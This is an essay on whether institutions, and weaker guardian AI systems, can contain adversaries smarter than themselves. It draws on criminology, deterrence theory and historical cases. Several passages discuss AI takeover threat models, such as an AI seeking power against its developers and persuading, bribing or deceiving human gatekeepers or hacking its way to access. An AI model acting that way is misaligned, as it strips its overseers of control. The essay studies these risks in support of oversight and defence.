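# Can weaker institutions contain a smarter adversary?

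## What is the argument that institutions can contain minds smarter than their own?

Tax offices, courts and police forces deal every day with people cleverer than the officials handling their cases. A gifted mathematician pays her taxes, although the clerk who checks her return could not follow her research. A jury convicts a fraudster whose scheme none of the jurors could have designed. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the leading AI companies aim to build systems that can do anything a human can do, and *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress will not stop at that level. If ordinary officials can keep brilliant people within the law, perhaps people and their institutions can also keep control of machines smarter than they are.

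In this argument, a defender (a person, institution or AI system) tries to contain an adversary (a person, group or AI system). Containment means keeping the adversary from causing serious harm or gaining control, whether or not anyone catches or destroys it. The capability gap is how far the adversary's problem-solving ability exceeds the defender's, counting the defender's tools and organisation.

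### The premises

The argument runs in four steps, each of which faces its own test.

1. Institutions contain humans who are smarter than the officials assigned to them. The test is how well police and courts catch clever offenders.
2. They do so by means other than intelligence, such as legal authority, numbers, surveillance, control of infrastructure and the advantage of being in place first. Here it matters what a state has that a clever individual lacks, how much cleverness those assets can offset, and when superior skill has beaten superior resources all the same.
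3. Those means would also work on AI systems more capable than their overseers. This depends on which advantages survive the change of adversary, and the record of institutions with misbehaving AI agents offers some early evidence.
4. So a defender need not match its adversary's intelligence. The conclusion might hold for small gaps and fail for large ones, which raises the question of whether there is a gap beyond which the weaker defender must lose. It also has to work in practice, in safeguards and in AI systems that guard more capable ones.

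The taxpaying genius is weaker evidence for the opening premise than she seems. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that a state can coerce the unwilling only because enough other people cooperate voluntarily. Their reasons include long-term interest, concern for others, habit, and the wish to do as their neighbours do. Most clever people who obey the law probably also do so willingly, and many of them would pay their taxes even if the tax office were much weaker. Clever people who set out to break the law and failed are better evidence, but they are fewer and much harder to count.

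The argument's everyday cases may also compare the wrong parties. An offender may be brighter than the detective on the case, but the detective has a laboratory, an archive, informants and several hundred colleagues. A large group of competent people working towards one goal may out-think any individual. If so, the capability gap in most everyday cases is small or even favours the institution, and those cases show only that a larger intelligence can contain a smaller one. The argument needs cases in which adversaries out-thought the whole institution and lost anyway. A sufficiently capable adversary could out-think fifty detectives, but a court order that freezes a bank account takes effect however clever the account holder is, provided that the money is still there.

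Hart also said that the arrangement depends on a condition he called approximate equality. People differ in strength and agility, he wrote, and even more in intellectual capacity, but no individual is powerful enough to dominate the others without help for more than a short time, since "even the strongest must sleep". If some people were vastly more powerful, lawbreakers might be stronger than the law's supporters. Sanctions would then fail, and the weak would have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get. Hart's example was relations between states of very unequal strength, which had shown this pattern for centuries.

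Hart's equality is one of power and tolerates wide differences in intellect, which supports the view that institutions can contain smarter minds. But he expects equality of power because of facts about human bodies, which may not apply to AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom to list limits of brains that computers don't share. Computers need not tire after hours of work, their clock speeds are some ten million times the firing rate of neurons, and people can copy them far more easily than brains.

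### Intelligence, capability and power

Much of the disagreement comes from three words that writers on AI often use interchangeably. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of mental abilities, including planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He excludes broader notions such as success in achieving one's objectives. Capability is what a person or system can do at a given task. Drexler, in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, shows that the ability to learn and the ability to perform can differ greatly. A child may have few skills but learn quickly, while an expert with a certain form of amnesia performs superbly but learns nothing. Capability can also be very uneven. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of AI models in 2024 that solved complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letters in a word.

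Carlsmith describes power as the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money, weapons, public office and passwords are all examples. The essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* borrows a distinction from a fantasy novel between inherent power, which people possess as part of themselves, and granted power, which others lend or give them. Nearly all of a judge's power is granted. An AI system's reasoning ability is inherent, but its access to a company's servers is granted, at least at first.

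Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals settles the dispute before any case is examined. Under that definition, a criminal who ends up in prison was less intelligent than the police, and no institution ever contains a smarter mind. Dwarkesh Patel makes a related complaint in *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, published in May 2026.

The word superintelligence has the same problem. Here it means an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That is close to Bostrom's 2014 definition, which covers cognitive performance but not resources, so a system could meet it and still have no money, allies or legal standing. Other definitions require more. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a superintelligence outperforms collective human expertise, so it outthinks the whole institution as well as any one official. Bensinger and colleagues define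 it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Under that definition, asking whether an army could contain such a system amounts to asking whether the weaker army would win. Both definitions may describe something that developers will one day build, but the dispute is over whether better thinking leads to greater military strength.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a future in which people and organisations keep control of advanced AI, and they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the essay, quotes their proposal to unpack intelligence into capability and power. The proposal is an improvement because it directs attention to what each side can do to the other, but capability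 still matters because some capabilities are routes to power. Carlsmith defines "advanced capability" in terms of such routes, as outperforming the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. A system with these skills can persuade people to grant it power or hack its way to access that nobody granted.

*AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay in The New Atlantis, treats intelligence as potential power that its owner must convert into actual power, often painstakingly, in an unforgiving world. Institutions have time to react and places to intervene if that conversion is slow and visible, but they may have neither if it is fast and hidden. Defining intelligence and power cannot settle how readily one converts into the other. Narayanan and Kapoor extend their picture to AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but write that they do not know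 what comes after it.

### Preventing, catching and keeping control

Institutions have at least three separate goals when dealing with an adversary: to prevent harmful acts, to catch whoever commits them, and to keep the adversary from gaining control. An accountant might empty a pension fund and go to prison two years later. The auditors failed to prevent the theft and the police caught the thief, but he could never have taken over the regulator, let alone the state. If he had escaped abroad, the police would have failed too, but the state's hold on power would have been just as secure. This is why governments can tolerate a lot of unsolved crime.

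Containment, as defined above, covers preventing serious harm and keeping control. Catching offenders helps indirectly, by removing them and deterring others. This works tolerably well when each crime is small relative to the society it harms. It works badly against an act so large that nobody can punish it afterward, or against an adversary that threats of punishment do not deter.

Carlsmith separates harm from loss of control by comparing a nuclear meltdown with an agent that seeks power. Contamination from a meltdown is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it. He argues that a system without that drive could still do a lot of damage, but only as much as its existing power allowed, and it would not resist when people stepped in. His case for existential risk therefore treats two events as separate steps.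 In the first, AI systems seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of total damage. In the second, this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity. A reader can accept that the first is likely and still doubt the second.

Much of the literature tries to show that AI systems might seize vast amounts of power. That isn't enough to show that humans would lose theirs, and Bales also notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that writers have comparatively neglected this second claim.

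These distinctions limit what the evidence about humans can prove. Arrest and conviction figures measure how often offenders are caught, but the gravest fears about superintelligence are about it taking control. States might be very good at stopping clever offenders from taking over even if most of them got away with their crimes. And a nearly perfect arrest rate would be little evidence that states could contain an adversary that needs to succeed only once.

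### Why the argument matters to a guardian AI

A guardian AI is an AI system meant to detect or stop dangerous behaviour by other AI systems. The case for one is largely practical. AI agents can act too fast, and in too great a number, for human staff to follow, so monitoring them closely will probably involve other machines.

If the guardian has to be as capable as the system it watches, its developers must trust one very capable system to check another, and someone then has to watch the guardian. If a weaker guardian is enough, this chain of watchers can end early. The guardian could be an older or simpler system, which people have better reason to trust because they have used and tested it for longer and because it is less able to deceive its examiners. But the guardian must also be able to detect misbehavior, and an old model might be entirely honest and still miss it.

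If institutions contain smarter minds by means other than intelligence, those means might also help a guardian AI contain a smarter system. To check traders who are better at trading than she is, a bank's auditor needs the ledgers, the right to demand an explanation, and a manager who will suspend an account when she asks. A guardian AI would need similar things: a complete record of what the other system does, authority to cut off its access, a rule that risky actions wait for approval, and people who respond to alarms. It would depend on an organisation to provide all of these, so it would be only as strong as that organisation.

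Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call institutions an important source of stability but think they need serious reform. They favour a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. A guardian AI would fit naturally into such a portfolio but would be a poor substitute for the other defences.

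### The comparison with animals

The opposing view is that a large enough gap in intelligence makes the weaker side's assets irrelevant. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, finds one version of this view in six chains of argument by four speakers. The argument is that AI will quickly reach and pass human-level intelligence, and that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings. Humans therefore cannot control it, bargain with it or contest its decisions, and they are exposed to manipulation and catastrophe. On this view, authority and numbers offer little protection because both depend on people, whom the adversary can predict and exploit.

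The intuition is persuasive mainly because of how humans deal with animals. The 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ* uses the example of lions, which are bigger, stronger and faster than humans. Humans still keep them in zoos, hunt them for sport and hold them near extinction. Enough lions could overpower a tiger, because its abilities are only somewhat better versions of their own. Extra lions don't help against humans, because lions cannot understand what is happening to them, let alone respond to it. A superintelligence might have the same advantage over a police force.

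Long before computers, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind to resist them, in a passage Zagorac discusses in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*. Hume thought humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice in the proper sense. The worry about AI is that humans would be in the creatures' place. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, drew a similar conclusion at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said that a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, as Futurism's *Mommy Issues* reports. He therefore wants AI systems that care for people as a mother cares for her baby.

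Taken literally, Hinton's claim is wrong, because every convicted mastermind is a counterexample. He could fairly reply that differences in intelligence among humans are too small to count, since nobody has ever jailed a person as far above other people in intelligence as people are above lions.

Still, the animal cases are less clear than they look. The *Superintelligence FAQ* acknowledges that lions would tear apart a lone human with nothing to build from, but answers that a superintelligence would have all of human civilisation to work with. Carlsmith, who finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight", adds that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. A gap in intelligence evidently does not confer control by itself. Human dominance also owes a good deal to coordination and to knowledge built up over generations, and an uneducated person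 alone would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

Carlsmith gives most weight to a different disanalogy. Chimpanzees did nothing deliberate to steer the evolution of humans, whereas developers control many aspects of how they build and empower an AI system. He treats whether that control will be adequate as a separate question. People also own the computers, power supply and bank accounts that an AI system would need, while lions held nothing comparable. However, an AI system could take control in a way humans never did with lions, because human institutions rely on gatekeepers who can be persuaded, bribed or deceived.

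## How well do police and courts catch offenders who are smarter than they are?

In March 1996, Robert Jordan and 500 other applicants took a written test for police jobs in southeastern Connecticut. It included the Wonderlic, a short test of cognitive ability. Jordan scored 33, above the median for every occupation in the test's manual and well above the 21 the manual suggested for a patrol officer. New London refused to interview him because it interviewed only applicants who scored between 20 and 27. City officials believed that smarter recruits would get bored and leave soon after expensive training.

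Jordan sued and lost. In *Jordan v. City of New London* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit said the policy might be unwise. Jordan had offered some evidence that high scorers are no less satisfied in their jobs, but the judges held that the city needed only a rational reason for the policy, even if that reason was wrong. ABC News reported in *Court OKs Barring High IQs for Cops* (2000) that Jordan, by then a prison guard, had scored the equivalent of an IQ of 125. The average score for American police officers was 21 to 22 points, equivalent to an IQ of about 104.

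Hughes (2003) points out in *Jordan v. The City of New London, Policing Hiring and IQ* that the case fitted a stereotype of the police and may have reinforced it. One city's hiring rule is poor evidence about police forces in general. The national average for officers, 104, is more informative. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 40% of people score above 104. If individual intelligence decided who gets caught, the offenders among them should mostly get away.

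### Do police catch clever offenders less often?

Criminologists call a weaker version of that prediction the differential detection hypothesis, which is that police catch cleverer offenders less often for the same offences. It could explain away one of criminology's best-known findings, that people with low IQs commit more crime.

*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) compared the intelligence scores of Finnish men born in 1987 with nine measures of offending from official records. Recorded crime fell in a mostly straight line as intelligence rose, with some bending at the very lowest and very highest scores. According to Stewart-Williams in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the sample had more than 20,000 men, nearly everyone in the cohort, and the scores came from compulsory military service, so volunteers did not skew the results.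 But official records contain only the crimes that the authorities know about, so the smarter men may have committed fewer crimes or hidden more of them. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* found fewer rearrests among young offenders with higher IQs, which could have either explanation.

To choose between the explanations, researchers need to know about crimes the police missed, so they usually ask offenders. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, asked 13-year-olds in Dunedin, New Zealand, about their own delinquency. Some of the delinquent children had police records, while others had none despite reporting as much delinquency and equally serious acts. If intelligence had helped the second group avoid the police, its members should have had higher IQs. The two groups' IQs did not differ significantly, and both groups scored lower than the children who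 were not delinquent.

That is a neat but narrow test of the hypothesis. Thirteen-year-olds probably plan few of their offences carefully, and cleverness can't much help an offender who acts on impulse.

Studies of older people lean the other way. Several use Add Health, a survey that has followed a nationally representative sample of American pupils from the mid-1990s into adulthood. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) found that participants with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest for criminal behaviour. *Intelligence is associated with criminal justice processing* (Beaver, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) linked IQ to outcomes from arrest to incarceration. *The relationship between academic achievement and likelihood of police arrest among delinquents* (Yun, Cheong and Walsh, 2013) also found fewer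 arrests among students who did better at school, even after accounting for delinquency and self-control.

The size of the effect matters more here than its direction. *No evidence of racial discrimination in criminal justice processing* (Beaver, DeLisi and colleagues, 2013) includes a model of arrest among 3,029 men from the Add Health study, controlling for the lifetime violence they reported. In that model, each additional standard deviation of verbal IQ multiplied the odds of ever having been arrested by 0.89, a difference too small to be statistically significant in that sample. For a man with a 40% chance of arrest, this would mean a chance of about 37%. If the same ratio held for three standard deviations, a large extrapolation from a vocabulary test, his chance would be about 32%.

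The true effect could be larger for crimes that reward planning, because the model compares men who reported similar amounts of violence, but not similar amounts of theft or fraud. Some of the apparent advantage may also come from lenient treatment rather than from out-thinking the police. An officer may let an articulate student go with a warning and arrest a less articulate one for the same act.

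Etzler, Rettenberger and Rohrmann (2023), in *A Moderated Mediation Analysis to Further Examine the Role of Verbal Intelligence*, also found that people with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to evade detection. Of their 305 participants in Germany, 172 were prison inmates, so the sample is good for studying how convicts differ from others but can't show how often clever offenders avoid being caught in ordinary life.

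### Oleson's survey of people with very high IQs

General surveys include few people of exceptional intelligence, so the criminologist James Oleson recruited 465 people with IQs of at least 130 for a study he describes in *Criminal Genius*. They came from a society that admits only people who score above 99.9% of the population, from elite universities, and from prisons in the United States and Britain. Their mean IQ was 148.7. Oleson began the postal questionnaire in January 1997 and surveyed a control group of 756 people, with a mean IQ of 115.4, in March 2004.

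The questionnaire listed 72 offences, from abuse of work privileges to homicide. For each one, participants reported whether they had ever done it, how often, and whether it had led to arrest or conviction. Oleson also interviewed 44 of the high-IQ participants.

According to Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes*, the high-IQ group reported higher rates of offending for 50 of the 72 offences and had significantly fewer convictions per reported offence. White-collar crime rose with IQ across the whole range. In Oleson's trend line, the share of people who admitted any such crime was roughly half in the lowest IQ band and grew by about three percentage points with each ten-point band. Marvelli (2017), an FBI intelligence analyst who reviewed *Criminal Genius*, adds that the high-IQ offenders had lower rates of arrest, prosecution, trial and sentencing. He considers this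 some evidence for differential detection, the idea that smarter offenders are less likely to be caught.

*Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012), a separate paper on eight violent crimes, seems to contradict the book. It found that the high-IQ group had a higher rate of arrest than the controls, though a lower level of conviction. The higher arrest rate may partly reflect counting arrests per person rather than per offence. Suppose that 100 controls commit 200 offences and the police make 20 arrests, while 100 people with high IQs commit 1,000 offences and the police make 50 arrests. The high-IQ group has more than twice as many arrests per person, but each of its offences is half as likely to lead to an arrest.

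The type of crime probably matters too. Robbery and assault have victims who call the police, but nobody may ever notice a falsified account. Oleson also recruited prisoners for the high-IQ group and none for the control group, which must have raised the high-IQ group's number of arrests and should have raised its convictions as well. Its conviction figure was nevertheless lower, so some of its advantage may have come after arrest. The high-IQ suspects may have had better lawyers, made better witnesses, or left too little evidence for a prosecutor to use.

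Self-reporting is a particular problem for a study of undetected crime, because an invented crime counts as one the police failed to solve. Boasting therefore makes a group look better at evasion. One interviewee claimed responsibility for more than a dozen unsolved murders. Criminologists use self-reports widely, and Quartz notes that the results generally agree with official statistics. This is some reassurance about ordinary offending, but less about a small group, where a few extravagant claims could change the totals.

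The groups were also hard to compare. People who join a high-IQ society may differ from other intelligent people, and several other societies had refused to take part. The controls' average IQ was a standard deviation above the general population's, so the survey compared very clever people with fairly clever ones. Oleson had to estimate some participants' IQ from school tests, education or occupation. The two surveys were seven years apart, and copying music and breaking into computers became much easier in that time. If the high-IQ group committed more of the petty offences that almost never reach a court, such as copyright violations, it would have fewer convictions per offence even if its members were no better at avoiding conviction.

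Other research also gives reason to doubt that the sample was typical. Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, analysed a large American youth survey and found less offending at low and high IQs than in between. Oleson's results, which he describes as preliminary, make it plausible that very clever offenders have an advantage, but they give no reliable estimate of its size.

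### How often do police catch anyone?

Most offenders get away with most crimes, so any advantage from being smarter adds to odds that are already good. Police "clear" a crime when they arrest and charge a suspect, or when they identify one but cannot make an arrest, for instance because the suspect has died. By the FBI's count, American police cleared about 52% of murders in 2022, 37% of violent crimes overall and 12% of property crimes.

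Those percentages leave out crimes that victims never report. *How Effective Are Police?* (Baughman, 2020) includes them, using figures from 1990, when there were about 30.7 million offences in the United States and police heard of fewer than half. The number of arrests equalled 16% of reported offences but only 7.5% of all offences. For robbery, the figures were 21% and 12%. Murder was the exception, at 78%. The ratios are rough because police may arrest three people for one burglary or one person for ten burglaries.

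Business executives are probably smarter than the average burglar, and they have better lawyers. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates how many corporate frauds stay hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old misconduct. The paper compares the frauds that came to light at these companies with those at other companies. It concludes that only about a third of corporate frauds surface in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

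So two-thirds of these frauds stay hidden, which is a poor record for auditors and regulators. The third that are exposed is still higher than the arrest figure for robbery, though the two numbers measure different things, since exposing a fraud need not send anyone to prison. Even an intelligent executive risks exposure, because a fraud can last for years, involves colleagues who may talk, and leaves a trail in the accounts.

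### The arithmetic of repeated offences

Police solve few crimes, but prisons still contain some competent criminals because offenders rarely stop at one crime. If each offence carries the same independent chance of capture, *p*, the chance of at least one capture in *n* offences is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of capture per offence | After 1 offence | After 10 | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
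| 7.5% | 7.5% | 54% | 98% | over 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

An offender skilful enough to cut the risk of capture from 5% to 1% per offence can commit about five times as many crimes before being caught, but is still likely to be caught eventually if they keep offending. At 5%, the cumulative chance of capture passes one half at the 14th offence, and at 1% it does so at the 69th.

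The Cicero Institute's *The Case for Incarceration* (2026), a report by an advocacy group, cites a study of people arrested in Washington, D.C., in which active offenders committed an average of 9 to 17 serious offences a year. With Baughman's overall figure of 7.5%, someone offending at that rate would have a 51% to 74% chance of at least one arrest within a year.

Oleson's *High-IQ Crime* quotes a prisoner who had been a management consultant, lost his job and robbed his first bank at 43. He had never broken the law before and knew no criminals to ask, so he carried out a feasibility study. His method was simple and depended on exact timing. Police caught him at the third bank, and the detectives told him that they would probably never have found him if he had got away that day. He had already decided that it would be his last robbery. At the 1990 arrest figure for robbery, three attempts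 carry about a 32% chance of at least one arrest, so he was somewhat unlucky.

The formula is too simple. Offenders learn from experience, which lowers the risk of each new crime, but they also leave evidence that lets detectives connect their crimes, which raises it. More importantly, some offenders are harder to catch than others. Blumstein and Cohen warned that estimates from arrest records usually assume the same chance of arrest for everyone, and so ignore a possible core of professionals who commit many crimes at low risk. Suppose that half of all offenders face a 9% risk per crime and the other half 1%. The average is still 5%, but after 50 crimes each, police would have caught about 69% of offenders instead of 92%, and almost all of those still free would be from the 1% group.

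Eventual capture is also weak protection for victims. If each crime carries a 5% chance of capture, an offender commits an average of 19 crimes before the one that leads to capture. At 1%, the average is 99.

Repetition doesn't help the police stop an adversary that needs to succeed only once. If they have a 5% chance of stopping a single decisive act, the chance stays at 5% however many burglars they catch. But a large plan usually takes many steps, and each one is another chance for someone to discover it. If a plot requires fifty separate purchases, meetings or intrusions, and each has a 5% chance of alerting somebody who can stop it, the chance of discovery is again 92%. This works only if people can observe the steps and recognise what they are for, and a clever plotter will try to use steps that look innocent.

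### The hunt for Ted Kaczynski

Ted Kaczynski is perhaps the best-known case of a brilliant offender against a large police organisation. He entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics and taught at Berkeley before he moved to a cabin in Montana without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 he planted or posted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. The FBI led a task force that grew to more than 150 full-time staff. He built his bombs largely from scrap, left false clues, and evaded investigators for about 17 years.

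Ted Kaczynski's own writing led to his capture. In 1995 he demanded that newspapers publish his 35,000-word essay against industrial society, and *The Washington Post* printed it that September. His sister-in-law, Linda Patrik, already suspected him, and when his brother David read the essay, he recognised its ideas and turns of phrase. David contacted the FBI through a lawyer. Agents compared the essay with Kaczynski's old letters, obtained a search warrant and arrested him in April 1996.

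The case shows that a careful individual can evade capture for a long time, and that catching him depended little on anyone outsmarting him. He wanted an audience, and he could get one only by giving millions of people a long sample of his prose. One reader, who had known him since childhood, recognized the writing. Investigators then needed only to check the lead and use their legal power to search his home. He might well never have been caught if he had cared less about persuading people.

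His long run is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because an offender with a 5% risk of capture at each of 16 bombings would have a 44% chance of completing all of them without being caught. The case is famous partly because it ended in an arrest that revealed who he was. If an equally able bomber had stopped after the third device and never written to a newspaper, the case would be unsolved and his IQ would be unknown.

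Kaczynski could frighten the country and kill people for years, but he never threatened the state's control because he had no means of taking power from anyone.

### How large a gap do these cases cover?

The widest gap for which figures exist is about 45 points, or three standard deviations, between Oleson's high-IQ group (mean 148.7) and the average police officer (104). Roughly one person in 1,700 scores as high as the group's average. Offenders with that large a lead may have a real advantage, but many still end up in court, especially those who keep offending.

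Nobody can extend the trend line much further with the same data. An IQ score measures how rare a person's result is among other people, not how much better that person thinks. A mind that would outperform every human on every question has no IQ score, so the trend line gives no estimate of its chance of capture. The 45 points are also the gap between an offender and a single officer. The gap between the offender and the whole police force was smaller, if it existed at all.

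However clever the offenders in these studies were, they had a good deal in common with the people who chased them. Each could be in only one place at a time, and most had relatives.

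## What does a state have that a clever individual lacks?

A state can stop a clever offender without out-thinking him if it can freeze his money, watch the roads he has to use and wait until he sleeps. Its main advantages are legal authority, numbers, surveillance, control of infrastructure and prior positioning, which means already holding the territory, systems, records and loyalties when a conflict begins. Each advantage depends on some fact about the adversary, so each has exceptions. The threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and freezing a bank account doesn't affect someone who keeps his savings in cash. Whether the same facts would hold for an AI system is a separate question.

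### Legal authority

A prosecutor can get a suspect's bank records without tricking him into showing them. She sends the bank a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. The bank's lawyers check that the order is valid, a clerk copies the records, and the suspect may hear nothing about it for months. Phone companies, airlines and landlords comply in much the same way. A judge can also order the bank to freeze the account, and can jail a witness who refuses to testify.

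These orders go to people and companies other than the suspect, so his intelligence matters little at this stage. The recipients have a licence, a job or a reputation to protect, and few of them will risk it for a customer. The power to compel depends on the suspect needing other people's services or silence. It weakens when those people fear him more than the court, and it usually applies only within the state's borders.

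Legal authority also acts on the offender himself, through the threat of punishment. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats offending as an ordinary economic choice. In his model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility (its average value to him, counting the chance of punishment) exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. Let *Y* be the gain from the offence, *p* the chance of conviction, *f* the punishment converted into money, and *U* the value the offender puts on each outcome. The expected utility is then

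*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

Raising *p* or *f* lowers this total and discourages the offence. For an offender who neither likes nor dislikes risk, only the product of the two matters. If we ignore what he could have earned honestly in the time, a $10,000 theft with a 5% chance of conviction is worthwhile to him unless the punishment would cost him more than $200,000. If he is clever enough to cut the chance to 1%, the punishment would have to cost him more than $1 million to deter him.

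In theory, a state can deter clever offenders with harsher punishments. This would also save money, because police and courts are expensive. Becker showed that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to convict very few of them and punish those few extremely harshly.

The evidence suggests that severe punishment is a poor substitute for a high chance of capture. In *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. According to a US National Institute of Justice summary of his research, even draconian punishment is ineffective when criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity.

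Becker reported the same pattern in early American crime data and inferred that offenders, on balance, like risk. In his model, a 1% rise in the chance of conviction, *p*, lowers the expected utility of the offence by 1% of *p* × [*U*(*Y*) − *U*(*Y* − *f*)], where the bracket is the whole difference in utility between getting away with it and paying the penalty, *f*. A 1% rise in *f* only makes the worst outcome slightly worse, and someone who likes risk minds a further dollar of loss less when he has already lost a lot. A more mundane explanation is that few people planning a burglary think about the ninth and tenth years of a sentence. Either way, an offender who has made his own capture very unlikely is mostly undeterred, and longer sentences won't change that.

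But talented people usually have more to lose. Becker noted that the same prison sentence costs more to people who could earn more outside. A surgeon earning $400,000 a year would lose $2 million in income over five years in prison, while a labourer earning $20,000 a year would lose $100,000. Counting only lost income, the two would face the same expected loss if the surgeon were one-twentieth as likely to be convicted. This may be partly why clever people commit less crime, even if police catch them less often for the crimes they do commit.

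Deterrence also has a limit, because no state can take more from an offender than he has. Someone already serving life without parole, or someone who plans to die, has little left for the state to take. Prison still protects the public from a man who doesn't fear it, but only while he is in it.

### Numbers

Keeping one guard post occupied at all times takes 168 hours a week, so it needs at least five people working 40 hours each. The prisoner is one person, and he sleeps for about a third of those hours.

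Having more people also lets police follow many leads at once. If an investigation produced 1,000 tips and each took a day to check, one detective would need about four years, while 100 detectives would finish in two working weeks. Police can also send each piece of evidence to a specialist, whereas a bomber may have to be his own chemist, electrician, driver and forger, and may be caught because of a mistake in the skill he knows least well.

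In June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, made an ingenious escape from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. They cut through the steel walls of their cells, explored the tunnels below and crawled through a steam pipe to a manhole in the street outside. More than 1,000 officers then searched the woods in shifts. Matt and Sweat had to break into cabins for food and shelter, and left DNA behind in one of them. After about three weeks, officers shot Matt dead, and a state trooper wounded and captured Sweat two days later near the Canadian border.

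Ordinary arrest rates understate what a state's manpower can do, because police divide their effort among millions of offences. Becker cites a presidential commission's estimate that American police and courts in 1965 spent an average of about $500 on each reported major felony and almost $1,000 on each murder. A frightened state can concentrate its effort on one person, as the FBI did in its hunt for Ted Kaczynski. But extra staff only work through existing leads faster, and Kaczynski stayed free until his brother supplied a better one.

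Large numbers of people are also of little use if they won't cooperate. In August 1945, ten German nuclear scientists in British custody heard on the radio that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Atomic Archive's *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall* records their reaction. Horst Korsching said that the Americans were evidently capable of "real cooperation on a tremendous scale". He thought this would have been impossible in Germany, where each scientist had called the others unimportant. Walther Gerlach shouted back that this was untrue of the uranium group.

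The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The Germans had far fewer resources. According to German History in Documents and Images, they told the minister Albert Speer in June 1942 that building a bomb with the resources at hand would take at least three to five years. But the Americans also had many of the world's best physicists, so their success is poor evidence that a large workforce can replace brilliance.

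### Surveillance

The British were secretly listening to Korsching and Gerlach through microphones hidden in Farm Hall, the English country house where they held the ten scientists from July 1945 to January 1946. The ten included Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, and Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of nuclear fission.

Military Wiki's *Farm Hall, Godmanchester* reproduces a conversation from 6 July, three days after the internment began. Kurt Diebner wondered whether the house had microphones. Heisenberg laughed and replied that the British were "not as cute as all that". He doubted that they knew the real methods of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, and thought them a bit old-fashioned in that respect. *After the war*, an account of the internment, raises the question of whether the two men were naive or were teasing the British.

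What they said later suggests that they were naive. By September, Heisenberg was worried about his wife and children in Germany and was threatening to withdraw his parole, his promise not to escape. He told colleagues that Hahn would speak to the British major in charge and claim to have had tremendous trouble persuading Heisenberg to wait. Heisenberg thought this would keep up the pressure, but said he did not want to withdraw his parole in the near future. A colleague warned against pushing so far that they would have to carry out the threat. The British therefore had a full account of the bluff before they had to respond to it, and it is hard to see why anyone who suspected a microphone would have explained it so clearly.

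The British also had much more practice than their detainees. The Australian War Memorial's *Walls have ears* describes how they had processed more than 10,000 prisoners of war at two other country estates, where German-Jewish refugees listened in on unguarded conversations. On his third day in the house, Heisenberg was guessing about a technique that British intelligence had refined over years.

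Even successful eavesdropping has limits. The Allies transcribed only the passages they considered important and then reused the discs, and for most of the conversations only English translations survive, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022). Historians still disagree about whether the ten scientists had wanted to build a bomb for Hitler, and people on opposite sides quote the same transcripts. The microphones were good for learning what the scientists knew and what they planned to do next, but less useful for establishing what they had wanted several years earlier.

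Most of the records available to a state concern people whom nobody suspects, whereas Farm Hall's listeners knew from the start whom to listen to. Phone companies log calls for billing, and shops keep card receipts for their accounts. When a crime comes to light, investigators search those records for whoever was near the scene. To evade that search, the offender would have had to be careful before he knew which records would matter, perhaps before he had even thought of the crime.

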